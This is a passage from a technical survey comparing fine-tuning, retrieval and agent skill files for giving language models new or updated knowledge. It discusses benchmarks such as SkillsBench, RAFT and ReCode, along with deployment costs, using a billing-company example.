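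With only a brief description of the update in the prompt, 74.6% of the programs adopted it at least partly, on average. Of those, 42.6% ran without an error. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about 32% of all the programs adopted the update and ran. With the full documentation added, 66.4% of the programs that adopted the update ran. These run rates don't measure whether the code does the right thing.

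Prompts that made the models reason about the update or check their own code raised the share of code that ran by a further 11.3 points, and checking helped more than reasoning beforehand. The checklist covered whether the old function was gone, whether the new one had all its required arguments, and whether the model had made up any extra arguments. For the billing library, a similar prompt could have the model find and replace `send_invoice` in its code.

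Ashik and colleagues' own breakdown suggests that only some of these failures come from a conflict between old knowledge and new documentation, although they present the failures as such a conflict. Among the programs that failed to adopt an update, 16.4% used the old function, while 42.1% left the updated feature out. Those omissions could equally come from habit or from not understanding the update. More than a third of the updates were new functions, which have no old version for the model to remember. Among the programs that adopted an update but didn't run, the most common reported problem was wrong parameters, at 26.6%.

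*NovelAPIBench* allows a rough check. If old knowledge often overrode the documentation, models should do worse on changed functions than on new ones. With full documentation, five of the six models did slightly better on the changed ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for instance, solved 74.8% of the tasks with changed functions and 70.6% of those with new ones. The two groups come from different mixes of libraries, so small differences mean little, but the results show no sign that old knowledge greatly hurt performance.

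With only usage examples in the prompt, all six models did worse on the changed functions. Old knowledge therefore seems to cause the most trouble when the documentation doesn't state the change. An example that calls `issue_invoice` shows the new function, but it doesn't show that `send_invoice` has stopped working. A release note for a model should include the new function, its full signature, and the fact that the old function no longer works.

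## Can a skill be written down and retrieved instead of trained?

Written instructions can replace training for many skills if the model can already do most of the steps. In tests from 2026, instructions chosen by experts helped agents complete considerably more tasks, including tasks that take a specialist hours. The benefit shrinks when the agent has to find the right instructions among thousands. There is little evidence so far on whether training the model on the same instructions works better.

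### How an agent uses a skill file

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a file system or a web browser, to work on a task over many steps. A skill file gives an agent written instructions for one kind of task. *SkVM* (2026) describes three layers in a skill file: metadata (the skill's name, a short description and the conditions for using it), the instructions, and companion files such as scripts and templates.

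Suppose the billing company writes a skill called `bill-late-customers`, with the description "Use for invoicing customers whose payment is overdue". An employee asks the agent to bill everyone who has not paid for September.

1. The agent's prompt already contains the name and description of every installed skill. The agent compares these with the request and picks `bill-late-customers`.
2. It opens the file, which adds the full instructions to its prompt.
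3. It follows the instructions. It lists the unpaid invoices, leaves out any that a customer has disputed, looks up each customer's currency and writes a program that calls `issue_invoice`.
4. Before sending anything, it runs a script from the skill's folder that compares the total with the company's accounts. If the totals differ, it goes back and corrects the program.

Developers call this staged loading "progressive disclosure". It lets a company install many skills, because each one takes up only a line or two of the prompt until the agent needs it.

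With skill files, the agent chooses what to open and the file supplies the procedure, whereas in the retrieval systems of the earlier sections, a search program chose passages and the model had to work out a procedure from them. A skill file usually supplies facts as well. In *SkVM*'s example, a skill for PDF files explains how to extract tables with pdfplumber, a library the model may not know how to use. With the same skill, the model merges files using pypdf instead of the outdated PyPDF2, although it could have merged them without the skill. *Knowledge-as-Skill* (Wu, 2026) uses the same layout for a company's documents, so a skill file can also contain only facts.

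### How much hand-picked skills help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, each with a set of skill files for that kind of work. The team estimates that a specialist would need at least an hour for 81 of the tasks, and more than four hours for 28 of those. They tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model, provides its tools and loads its skills. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skill files and three times without, and programs checked the results.

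On average, skill files raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. With skill files, GLM 5.1 solved 58.4% of the tasks, more than the best result without them, GPT-5.5's 51.5%. The success rate also depended on the harness. With skill files, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 61.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code but 53.1% in OpenHands, an open-source alternative.

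| Tasks solved (%) | Without skill files | With skill files |
|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0 | 70.8 |
| Media production | 23.3 | 47.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5 | 48.4 |
| Industrial systems | 23.9 | 39.6 |
| Finance | 19.1 | 33.3 |
| Office work | 40.5 | 53.0 |
| Software engineering | 37.6 | 49.2 |
| Mathematics | 45.7 | 55.4 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skill files help most with procedures that are rare in pretraining data, such as scientific signal processing. Software engineering, which supplied most examples in the previous two sections, gained less than almost any other field. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Skill-to-LoRA*, cite another benchmark, SWE-Skills-Bench, in which skill files for software engineering often made no difference or made results worse.

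*SkillsBench* uses skills that its contributors wrote independently of the tasks, and reviewers rejected any skill that gave away a solution. But they also rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. The average gain of 16.6 points therefore applies to tasks where instructions matter, and would probably be lower for an ordinary mix of work.

In a further test with three of the combinations, agents first wrote their own skill files for the task and then attempted it with only those files. Their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, whereas the expert-chosen files had added 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some agents never opened the files they had written, some put effort into writing files that they needed for the task itself, and some followed instructions that were wrong but stated confidently. A model can't write down a procedure it hasn't learned,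 so the benefit of a skill file seems to come from the expertise in it.

### Finding the right skill among thousands

Nearly all such evidence comes from tests in which someone has already picked the right skill (*SkillBuffBench*, 2026). *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (Su, Long and colleagues, April 2026) studies what happens when the agent has to search a large library of skills.

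Researchers took 5,400 problems from six existing datasets on theorems, logic, tool use, medical calculation, competition mathematics and programming. A language model drafted 636 skills for these problems, and experts revised them. Each skill explains how to solve a class of problems without revealing the answer to any test problem. The researchers then added 25,626 skill files from the web, so the skills written for the test made up only 2.4% of the library.

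The experiment compared three ways of presenting skills to the model. The simplest put the full text of the top BM25 keyword search result into the prompt. In the other two, the model saw only the names and descriptions of the top 50 results. It had to pick one skill to load in one method, and in the other it could decide whether to load any, as in progressive disclosure.

| Problems solved (%) | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-235B | Average of six models |
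|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 38.8 | 47.8 | 53.3 | 44.0 |
| Top search result in full | 45.5 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| Model may load skills from 50 | 43.2 | 48.5 | 59.9 | 48.3 |
| Model must pick one of 50 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 62.8 | 55.2 |
| Right skill supplied by hand | 61.6 | 64.4 | 67.5 | 61.4 |

Making the model pick a skill worked best, adding about 11 of the 17 points that the right skill would have added. Models are much better than keyword search at recognising which skill fits a problem. On the medical problems, BM25 ranked the right skill first 29.3% of the time, compared with 91.2% when Qwen3-32B reranked the top 50 results.

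The medical problems also account for more than half of the average gain from picking a skill, although they make up only a fifth of the test. A skill for a medical calculation contains the formula and a program that computes it, so it provides a fact and a tool as much as a method. On the programming problems, models gained an average of 3.6 points when they picked a skill and 9.4 when they received the right ones. Much of the benefit in this study may therefore come from retrieving the facts in skill files.

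Su and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant skills by supplying the right skill along with two, four or eight wrong ones that resembled the request. When the prompt contained all of them in full, accuracy fell sharply as the number of wrong skills grew. It fell less when the prompt listed only names and descriptions and the model chose which skills to open. Larger models weren't consistently better at ignoring the wrong skills. Adding more search results in full raised accuracy at first, then lowered it. An irrelevant procedure may be more harmful than an irrelevant fact, because the model may try to carry it out.

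Even two relevant skills can interfere with each other. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) tested 16 pairs of skill files for the same job. When both files were in the prompt, most outputs followed all the rules unique to one file and none of the rules unique to the other. The worked examples in the files caused this. Ending each file with an example that followed both sets of rules reduced such takeovers to between 1% and 15% of outputs, depending on the model. Telling the model which skill had priority did not bring back the dropped rules. If the billing company has one skill for invoices and another for its house style, it should probably merge them and include an example that follows both.

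### Whether agents open the files

A skill file is useless if the agent doesn't open it, and models differ greatly in how often they do. When Su and colleagues let the model decide, Llama 3.1 8B loaded a skill for 72.1% of the problems and Llama 3.3 70B for 11.1%. GPT-5.4 loaded one in 36.6% of cases when a correct skill was among the 50 candidates and in 3.6% when none was, compared with 21.8% and 16.9% for Qwen3-4B. The paper's abstract states that agents load skills at similar rates whether or not a correct one is available, but this is not true of GPT-5.4 or GLM-5.1, the two strongest models tested.

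Both were worse at judging when they needed help. When the candidates included a right skill, GPT-5.4 loaded a skill for 34.4% of the problems it had solved without one and 40.2% of those it had failed. Su and colleagues regard these similar rates as a serious flaw, but a model can't always tell in advance that it will fail, and opening a skill for an easy problem usually does little harm. The bigger problem is that GPT-5.4 loaded nothing for about 60% of the problems it couldn't solve alone.

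*SkillCore* (2026) reports an even lower rate, with agents loading a skill and then continuing to act in only 3.2% of the collected runs. Li and colleagues, however, found that agents usually did open the skills for their task, and that the remaining failures often came afterwards. Their agents received skills made for that kind of task, which is easier than choosing from a general library. Better search does not fully solve the problem either. In *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026), Luo, Kang and colleagues tested several search methods on Su and colleagues' benchmark and found that only part of each improvement in search accuracy carried over to the number of problems solved.

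### Calling tools from documentation

Researchers were already comparing written material with training for tool calls in 2023. Hsieh and colleagues studied giving a model a tool's documentation in place of demonstrations. Gorilla, a model from the same year, instead learned to write API calls through fine-tuning. It also used retrieval to keep up with changing documentation, according to a summary in *Anything2Skill* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

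Pan and colleagues compared two ways of writing down how to use a tool. They took the manuals for two command-line programs, qsv (which edits tables) and the GitHub CLI (which manages code projects). A language model turned each manual into skills that describe when to use a command, which steps to follow and what to avoid. For the GitHub CLI, 110 documents became 179 skills. The researchers then gave an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini the original passages, the skills or both.

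| Tasks completed (%) | qsv | GitHub CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 81.6 | 64.7 |
| Three retrieved passages from the manual | 95.4 | 76.5 |
| Retrieved skills | 92.0 | 82.3 |
| Both | 98.9 | 94.1 |

The skills contain only information from the manuals, so the improvement from adding them to the retrieved passages must come from better coverage or a more usable form. For qsv, though, the plain manual did slightly better than the skills. The GitHub CLI scores are consistent with 11, 13, 14 and 16 successes out of 17 tasks. If the test had only 17 tasks, skills beat passages by a single task.

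Pan and colleagues did not train a model on the same manuals, so their experiment can't show how training would compare. The best recent evidence on training for tool calls comes from Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation experiment, but it trained the model to use API descriptions rather than to work without them.

### Improving a skill file from experience

If an agent can't write a good skill file in advance, it may be able to write one after practising. *Retrieval-Augmented Skill Optimization via Cross-Harness Adaptation* (Chu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen-3.5-9B. Its method, RASO, never changes the model's weights. The model first writes a skill file from a description of the task and its tools, using a large public collection of skills. It then attempts a batch of 40 practice tasks and examines its failures. For each kind of failure, it searches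 the collection for relevant advice, rewrites that advice to fit its own tools and adds it to the file. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores better on a separate set of tasks.

The agents answered questions from documents (OfficeQA), edited spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench), did chores in a simulated house (ALFWorld) and shopped in a simulated online store (WebShop). The table shows GPT-5.6-Luna's scores on tasks it had not practised. SkillOpt, an earlier method, revises the file from the agent's own experience, without the public collection.

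| Score (%) | OfficeQA | SpreadsheetBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill file | 11.4 | 33.0 | 64.4 | 43.6 |
| Skill from the collection, unchanged | 11.4 | 33.2 | 56.0 | 42.2 |
| Skill written without the collection | 40.1 | 44.4 | 69.4 | 43.9 |
| The same, after practice (SkillOpt) | 45.5 | 57.0 | 72.6 | 45.2 |
| Skill written with the collection | 45.7 | 49.2 | 72.6 | 45.1 |
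| The same, after practice (RASO) | 49.0 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 46.6 |

Practice helped most with spreadsheets, where it added about 14 points with RASO and 13 with SkillOpt. It added one to six points on the other three tests. Using a retrieved skill without adapting it was useless or harmful, probably because most public skills refer to tools the agent doesn't have. For SpreadsheetBench, 92.9% of the retrieved skills came from a different harness.

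In one example, an agent had to calculate an average for each department in a spreadsheet, but department B had no qualifying rows. Without advice on empty groups, the agent's program skipped B and put C's average in B's cell. A skill for analysing satellite images included a rule for empty groups, and after the model adapted that rule to spreadsheets, the program left B's cell blank.

GPT-5.6-Luna's score on OfficeQA rose from 11.4% to 40.1% with its first skill file, before any practice. The model wrote that file from a description that included the output format, the tools and the scoring rule, so the gain may largely reflect knowing what the test required. The smaller Qwen-3.5-9B scored 33.1% without a skill file, which also suggests that GPT-5.6-Luna's low initial score wasn't due to a lack of ability. With RASO, practice added only one to three points to Qwen's scores. Each model revised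 its own file, so a weaker model may have drawn worse lessons from its failures.

These self-written files did better than those in *SkillsBench* at least partly because Chu and colleagues' agents had practice tasks with automatic scores and kept a revision only if it helped. The *SkillsBench* agents wrote their files once, without finding out whether the advice worked.

### The same skill as text and as weights

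Zhang and Qi made one of the few direct comparisons between giving a model a skill as text and training the model on it. They took 21 skills from SWE-Skills-Bench, with ten software engineering tasks for each. A language model read each skill file, made up requests that called for the skill, and wrote responses showing how to handle them. Zhang and Qi then trained a separate LoRA adapter on each set of responses, without the skill file in the prompt. When Qwen3.6-27B worked on a task, the system loaded the adapter for the relevant skill instead of adding the skill file to the prompt.

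| | Tasks solved, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| No skill | 59 |
| Skill file in the prompt | 54 |
| Skill trained into an adapter | 65 |

The adapters beat the text by 11 tasks and used 6.6% fewer tokens per step. They also seem to have learned something specific to each skill, since loading the adapter for a different skill lowered the score, as did training a single adapter on all the skills. However, they beat using no skill by only six tasks, which could easily be chance. Results also varied by skill. Both the text and the adapter raised the score from two tasks to six for a skill on writing changelogs, but lowered it from seven to three for one on monitoring Python programs.

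The selection of skills also makes the result hard to generalise. Zhang and Qi chose the seven skills that had helped in the original benchmark and 14 that had made no difference to success there. In their own test, the skill files made results slightly worse overall, which may be because the agent had room for only 32,000 tokens and a long file leaves less space for the code. The experiment shows that an adapter can replace a skill file that isn't helping much, but not whether training would beat a file that raises success by 16 points, as the average *SkillsBench* set did.

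Removing the skill file after training can cause its own problems. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) examines this kind of self-distillation, where some sentences in the demonstrations make sense only with the skill file in view. Models trained on them showed the resulting flaw in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs. Leaving those sentences out of the training loss reduced the flaw by 72.5% to 94.6% without lowering task success.

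A middle option is to train part of the prompt while leaving the model's weights unchanged. *SoftSkill* (2026) turns a skill file into 32 trained vectors that replace ordinary tokens in the prompt. These vectors beat optimised skill files by 4.5 points on SearchQA, a question-answering test, and by 12.5 points on LiveMath, a mathematics test. But unlike a file, the vectors can't be read or edited, so a company would have to retrain them when its procedure changed.

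### Notes and practice

The podcaster Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails too, so the teacher improves the notes for the student after that. Patel argues that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

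He bases this on his own attempts to have models edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. A model would begin to understand his preferences after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but lost that understanding when the session ended. Summaries did not preserve enough of it. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement he and the model had worked out together because the summary of their session left out the reason for it. *SKILL0* (2026) similarly argues that a model following a skill file is "executing skills, not learning them". The paper's method therefore trains agents with skills in the prompt and gradually removes them.

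A better summary could have kept the reason that was lost in Patel's example. His stronger claim is that some of what people learn by practice can't be put into words at all. That claim doesn't favour fine-tuning as it exists today. Patel also considers further training by trial and error, but objects that someone would have to build a practice environment for every small part of the job, whereas his human editors improved without one.

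The best reply is that agents improve from written experience, as Chu and colleagues' results on spreadsheets show. *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, a blog post, argues instead that the limits exist only for people who don't fully use the technology, but that claim is harder to test. The saxophone analogy also assumes a beginner. GPT-5.6-Luna could already write spreadsheet programs and needed notes about empty groups, so it was more like an experienced player reading about a new band's arrangements. Notes may well fail when a model lacks the underlying ability, as examples in the prompt did for Gemma 3 4B on planning puzzles.

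Patel expected written summaries to work better in software engineering than elsewhere because so much of that work is text, so the success with spreadsheets is compatible with his view. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to give one copy of a model notes from a set of practice runs, train another copy on the same runs, and compare the two on new tasks. Zhang and Qi's comparison doesn't do this, because both versions started from a finished skill file.

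The experiments cover procedures that fit into text and whose results a program can check, such as editing spreadsheets, running commands, calculating medical scores, repairing code and some media production. They don't test taste, a particular person's preferences, or expertise that builds up over months of work. The billing company could reasonably expect a skill file to help an agent bill the right customers in the right currency. It is an open question whether the file could teach the agent how firmly to write to an important customer who always pays late.

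## What happens when fine-tuning and retrieval are combined?

Fine-tuning and retrieval work well together when fine-tuning teaches the model to find or use documents. When it teaches the same facts that retrieval supplies, the combined gain is often less than the sum of the separate gains, and the combination can perform worse than retrieval alone.

The accuracy formula from the first section helps explain this. Its terms are r, the share of questions for which search finds the right text, and a_hit and a_miss, the model's accuracy when search succeeds and when it fails. Each way of combining the methods aims at a different term:

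- Training on the facts and also retrieving them should raise a_miss, because the model has something to fall back on when search fails.
- Training with documents in the prompt should raise a_hit.
- Training a model to decide when to search and what to search for should raise r.

### Teaching the facts and retrieving them too

The best-known evidence that the gains from fine-tuning and retrieval add up is a Microsoft study of farming advice, *RAG vs Fine-Tuning* (Balaguer, Benara and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 573 documents on agriculture in Washington State, totaling about two million tokens. They generated questions from the documents, had Llama 2 13B answer them with retrieval, and fine-tuned GPT-4 on the resulting pairs. The test had 273 questions curated by people, each with a guideline on what a good answer should contain. GPT-4 also graded the answers.

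| GPT-4 | Accuracy against the guideline (%) | Fully correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75 | 36 |
| Fine-tuned | 81 | 45 |
| Original model with retrieval | 80 | 60 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 86 | 61 |

By the first measure, fine-tuning adds six points, retrieval adds five, and together they add eleven. The margins of error are two to five points, so even these gains are not very certain. By the stricter measure, retrieval adds 24 points and fine-tuning then adds one more, or about three questions. The stricter measure is probably closer to what a farmer needs. For instance, when asked about the main concern with dust blowing off over-tilled fields, some models mentioned soil loss but left out air quality.

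Balaguer and colleagues also removed from the training data 1,000 questions that had close equivalents in at least three states, to see whether GPT-4 could answer them from what it had learned about other places. The share of its answers that resembled the reference answer rose from 47% to 72% after fine-tuning, and to 74% when retrieval was added. They don't report results for retrieval without fine-tuning, so this test can't show which method contributed more.

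Lakatos and colleagues found that fine-tuned models with retrieval scored below both retrieval alone and fine-tuning alone on all four of their measures of similarity to a reference answer. On ROUGE, for example, the averages were 0.229 for the combination, 0.254 for fine-tuning and 0.295 for retrieval. The researchers also varied how similar a passage had to be to the question, on a scale from 0 to 1, before it was added to the prompt. The original Llama-2-7B did best with a threshold of 0.5, while the fine-tuned version did best at 1, which rejects practically every passage, so retrieved text only lowered its scores.

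Results with more recent models are less dramatic. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models on BMW's car manuals, and the two GPT models also on its records of vehicle defects. In at least three of these six cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between retrieval alone and retrieval combined with fine-tuning. They conclude that retrieval alone is the most cost-efficient choice.

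These results are probably disappointing because ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses questions and answers with no documents in the prompt, which trains the model to answer from its weights but not to read. In the most extreme case so far, updating all of StableLM2's weights more than halved its accuracy when the prompt contained the right summary.

Even a small loss of this kind can cancel a large gain. In the first section's example, search succeeded for 80% of questions, and the model answered 90% of those and 10% of the others correctly, or 74% overall. Suppose training on the manual raises accuracy to 50% when search fails but lowers it to 80% when search succeeds. Overall accuracy is still 74% (64 + 10). Search succeeds four times as often as it fails, so each point of accuracy lost when it succeeds cancels four points gained when it fails.

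Training a model on the facts adds less when search works better, but search tends to get worse as a collection grows. When Balaguer and colleagues expanded their collection from 573 documents to 3,888, the top three results included the right passage for 75.0% of questions, down from 81.5%.

The form of the training material matters too. Adding fine-tuning to retrieval lowered accuracy on recent events when Ovadia and colleagues trained on plain articles, but it raised accuracy when Han and colleagues trained on rewritten texts and answers with explanations. None of these experiments tested what happens when the trained facts go out of date. If the billing company trains a model on `issue_invoice` and later renames the function again, the prompt will contradict the name the model was trained on.

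### RAFT: practising with right and wrong documents

Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, proposed training a model under the conditions it will face with retrieval. (This is a different team from the one that developed PriCoder.) They compare ordinary fine-tuning to studying for a closed-book exam, and retrieval without training to taking an open-book exam without having studied. Their method, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, builds its training data as follows:

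1. Take a question and the document that answers it.
2. Add four distractors, documents that don't help with the question.
3. In some of the examples, leave out the relevant document, so that the prompt contains only distractors.
4. Have GPT-4 write an answer that explains its reasoning and quotes the relevant passages word for word, with markers around each quotation.
5. Fine-tune the model to produce this answer from the question and the documents.

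One question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The training answer quotes one passage linking the family to the Oberoi Group and another placing the group's head office in Delhi. It does not use a passage about a hotel in Jakarta.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, using five datasets. PubMedQA contains yes-or-no questions about medical research, and HotpotQA contains questions that take several facts to answer. In the other three, the task is to write the right API call for loading a machine-learning model.

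| Score (%) | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with retrieval | 58.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no documents | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then retrieval | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT with retrieval | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| GPT-3.5 with retrieval | 71.6 | 41.5 | 29.1 | 60.2 | 65.6 |

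Adding retrieval to an ordinary fine-tuned model lowered its score on four of the five datasets. In one HotpotQA example, a model fine-tuned this way was asked to name a screenwriter and gave the title of one of his films. RAFT avoided these losses, but on Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub it only matched fine-tuning without documents. The clearest evidence for combining the two methods comes from Hugging Face, where RAFT beat the next best method by 13 points.

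We can learn little about facts by comparing RAFT with the original model, Llama 2. Llama 2 scored almost zero on HotpotQA even when given documents, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results to answering in the wrong style. Much of RAFT's lead may therefore come from learning how to phrase an answer.

The explanations and quotations helped on four of the datasets. Without them, RAFT's score fell by about 10 points on HotpotQA and 15 on Hugging Face, though it rose slightly on Torch Hub. Training with distractors also worked better than training with the relevant document alone. The best number of distractors varied from one for HotpotQA to three for Natural Questions.

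In RAFT, Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave the relevant document out of some training examples. They argue that this makes the model memorise some answers, which helps when retrieval fails. The best share of examples that included the document ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the dataset. *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (2025), which uses RAFT as a baseline, tests six values for this share and picks one separately for each case.

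Training examples that leave the document out also carry a risk, because they teach the model to answer confidently when the prompt doesn't support the answer. That is the wrong response to a question like the earlier one about paying in Bitcoin. A company worried about this could include examples in which the right answer is that the documents don't settle the question.

RAFT's tests used the same collection of documents as its training, so they can't show whether the reading skill carries over to new collections. Similar retrieval-aware training in *NovelAPIBench* did help with functions the model had never trained on.

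### ReCode: rewarding a model for following an update

*ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower problem, in which the prompt describes a change to a function but the model writes the old code anyway. It uses reinforcement learning to train models to follow such descriptions. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

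The data came from the release notes of libraries such as NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. For each change, GPT-4 wrote two pieces of code that do the same thing, one for the old version and one for the new. Experts checked them, leaving about 2,000 examples. During training, the model receives the description of the change and the old code, and must write the new code.

The reward has two parts. The model gets +1 if it puts its reasoning and its code in the required sections, and −1 if it doesn't. For the code itself, it gets −2 if the syntax is invalid, and otherwise

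reward = 3.5 × s − 1.5

where s measures how similar the code is to the expected answer, from 0 to 1, based on the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. An attempt with a similarity of 0.8 gets 1.3, and a perfect match gets 2.

The reward is crude because no one runs the code during training. A call to `issue_invoice` without `currency` would crash, but it would still earn partial credit for resembling the right call. Partial credit is useful, though, because the training algorithm learns by comparing eight attempts at the same task. If only exact matches were rewarded, eight failures would usually get the same score and the model would learn nothing from them. With one of the two algorithms tested, rewarding similarity raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's pass@1 by 7.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for rewarding exact matches.

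Wu and colleagues tested the models on a corrected version of *CodeUpdateArena*, whose invented updates could not have appeared in training. Here the models had to write a new function instead of converting old code, and every prompt described the update. HumanEval+ measures general programming ability.

| Tasks solved, pass@1 (%) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, updates | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder 7B v1.5, updates | DeepSeek-Coder 7B v1.5, HumanEval+ |
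|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.3 | 84.1 | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.4 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.0 |
| ReCode, GRPO algorithm | 74.6 | 82.3 | 63.6 | 67.7 |
| ReCode, DAPO algorithm | 78.7 | 81.7 | 63.6 | 68.9 |

ReCode improved both models on unseen updates by 4.5 to 11 points and lowered their general ability by only two to four points. Supervised fine-tuning helped one model slightly, hurt the other, and reduced general programming ability much more. The paper reports that Qwen lost 11.7 points on HumanEval+, but its scores give a loss of 13.9.

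These scores are far higher than those in the original *CodeUpdateArena* experiment, which counted a program only if it used the change. Wu and colleagues seem to count any program that passes the tests, so some of ReCode's gain could come from better programming in general. The slight drop on HumanEval+ makes that explanation less likely.

The researchers' reading of individual failures also suggests that the models learned to use the information in the prompt. Before training, Qwen often ignored the updated function or missed a new argument, which they call "laziness". Most of the failures that remained after training were unrelated to the update. In one, the model got the physics wrong when simulating a pendulum. ReCode also raised the number of tasks solved from 7 to 12 on a set of 20 that each involved several updates.

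The ReCode experiments cover only models with 7 billion weights and Python libraries for data science. Without ReCode training, a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion weights solved 75.7% of the tasks, about as many as the smaller model solved after training. A company that can run the larger model may therefore not need ReCode.

### Training a model to search

The retrieval systems described so far mostly search once, using the user's own words, so a question about `send_invoice` may retrieve only the old manual. A model that controls the search could detect that these pages are old, search for "send_invoice replaced", and find the release note.

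Developers can get this behaviour through prompting, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) lists prompt-only methods, such as ReAct, and supervised fine-tuning methods, such as Toolformer and Self-RAG. Supervised fine-tuning needs good demonstrations of when and how to search, which are hard to produce in large numbers. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for these demonstrations by rewarding the model for a correct final answer, so the model learns which searches help through trial and error.

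*Search-R1* (2025) combines the two by training a model to search while it reasons. The model can write a query between special markers. The system then runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues, searching again if it needs to. The paper reports average relative improvements of 41% and 20% for two models over retrieval baselines that used the same search program, training data and starting model. A relative gain of 41% would raise a model's accuracy from 30% to about 42%.

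*ReSearch* (2025) likewise trains a model to combine reasoning and search without demonstrations of the reasoning steps. In both cases the model learns to write queries, read results and answer questions together, so an overall gain in accuracy doesn't show how much comes from better searches. Repeated searching also makes each answer slower and more expensive. A company may not have to do this training itself, since coding agents such as Claude Code already search files repeatedly.

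### What each choice costs

Sturm and colleagues published formulas for the cost of each method, which can be used to compare the methods' costs for BMW's car manuals. The calculation below uses the prices they found for GPT-4o on Microsoft Azure in June 2025, so the amounts are illustrative.

With retrieval, the prompt contains 1,439 tokens, made up of ten 107-token passages and 369 tokens for the question and instructions. At $2.75 per million tokens, the prompt costs about 0.40 cents. An average answer of 55 tokens, at $11 per million, brings the total to 0.46 cents per question. The fine-tuned model needs only a 319-token prompt and gives shorter answers, so each question costs 0.12 cents.

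Training uses 13,936 question-answer pairs, each about 34 tokens long. At $27.50 per million tokens, one pass over them costs $13.03. Azure also charged $1.70 an hour to host a fine-tuned model, or $285.60 a week.

| | Preparation | Hosting per week | Per 1,000 questions | Total for a week with 10,000 questions | Total for a week with 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | $0.02 | None | $4.56 | $46 | $456 |
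| Fine-tuning | $13.03 | $285.60 | $1.16 | $310 | $415 |
| Both | $13.05 | $285.60 | $4.19 | $341 | $717 |

The savings from shorter prompts and answers would cover the cost of training after about 3,800 questions. Hosting is the larger expense, and covering it takes 500 questions an hour, day and night. A company that runs an open model on its own server pays for the server with either method. Sturm and colleagues put the cost of training Llama 3.2 3B at $2.96. By the same calculation, the savings cover that cost after roughly 9,000 to 45,000 questions, depending on how busy the server is.

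These amounts are small compared with the cost of wrong answers. Sturm and colleagues assume that a person needs $0.10 worth of time to check an answer and $1 worth to find it without the model. If users give up on the model after one wrong answer, the expected cost of a question is

cost = G + V + H × (1 − S)

where G is the cost of running the model, V the cost of checking, H the cost of a person finding the answer, and S the model's accuracy. One percentage point of accuracy is then worth a cent per question, about three times what fine-tuning saves on tokens. The combination would have to be about three points more accurate than retrieval alone to justify its cost at 10,000 questions a week, but only about 0.3 points at 100,000. A bad system can also cost more than it saves. On the defect records, where users could try again after a wrong answer, an unadapted model cost $1.43 per question,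 more than the $1 for a person working alone.

Retrieval has a much clearer advantage when facts need updating. Replacing one passage in the index costs about a thousandth of a cent. Retraining costs another $13.03 each time, or about $680 a year with weekly releases. Someone also has to write new training questions and check that the model hasn't lost older facts, which would probably cost far more than the training. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) recommends its fine-tuning approach for stable, expert-curated knowledge and for places with poor internet connections, and retrieval for large or frequently changing collections, though it did not compare the two by experiment.

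If a combined system was fine-tuned to teach it facts, then when those facts change, the model has to be retrained and the documents it retrieves have to be updated. A model trained to follow release notes, as in ReCode, should need only the new release note. Whether a RAFT model needs retraining depends on how much it has memorised, because when search fails it may still give an answer it learned from last year's manual.
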